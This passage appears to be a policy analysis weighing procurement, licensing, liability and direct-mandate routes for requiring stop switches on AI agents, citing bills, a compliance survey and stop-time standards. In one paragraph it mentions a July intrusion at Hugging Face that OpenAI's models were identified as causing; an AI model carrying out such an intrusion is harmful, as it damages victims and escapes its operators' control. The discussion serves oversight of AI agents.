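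| Route | Example | Companies it reaches | When someone would check the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop Rogue AI Act | Companies that sell to the government, and indirectly their suppliers | Before or during a contract |
| Licensing | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release |
| Liability | AI Agent Accountability Act, CLAIM Act | Companies whose agents cause certain harms | After someone sues |
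| Direct mandate | AI Kill Switch Act | Every company above a threshold | Whenever the regulator chooses, or after an incident |

Procurement is probably the quickest route. A software company that builds a switch for federal customers will usually sell the same product to everyone else, so the refund shop could benefit from a standard that does not bind it. But few bidders may be ready. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. If contractors are similar, a strict requirement on the first day would exclude most of them. Agencies could begin with contracts where agents handle payments or personal data, and extend the rule as more companies meet it.

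Buyers also need someone to check vendors' claims. Axios reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, create independent bodies to vet agent vendors. Those bodies could measure stop times, which buyers currently cannot compare.

A licence would let a regulator test the switch before anyone relied on the system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, a new federal department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The article also says some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders's office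 says advanced development would pause until the department was running.

Licensing could work for the few companies that develop such models. It would be impractical for ordinary business agents, because companies create them in large numbers and keep changing their tools and permissions. If the retailer needed a new licence whenever its search assistant gained a tool, it might stop reporting the changes. The bill also ties licensing to a permanent ban on superintelligence, so it will lose the votes of legislators who might accept licensing alone.

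Under a liability rule, a company chooses its own switch design and pays damages if the design fails. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents. A company facing such claims would have good reason to buy a better switch. But the bills would not help a supplier that an agent failed to pay, and a hacking victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face waited five days after disclosing the July intrusion for OpenAI to identify its models as the cause, and a smaller victim might never learn who was responsible.

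Liability is more useful once a standard exists than as a substitute for one, because courts would also need a way to judge whether a company had been careful. If a published standard required payment systems to refuse a revoked agent within 30 seconds, a company that took 15 minutes would have to explain why. Without a standard, each side would hire an expert to argue what counts as prompt.

A direct mandate is the only one of the four options that can bind every company in a defined group, including those that never sell to the government and those with too little money to be worth suing. It is also the hardest to correct if legislators choose the wrong threshold or deadline. A law could reduce that risk by stating the required result, such as no further payments after a stop command, and letting a regulator set and revise how many seconds the agent has to comply.

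The best route depends on who holds the switch. A mandate suits the largest providers, because there are few of them and one failure can affect thousands of businesses. Financial supervisors can set deadlines for banks and payment companies under powers they already have. For everyone else, procurement is a sensible start, because it would encourage vendors to build to a common test before the law requires small businesses to pass one.
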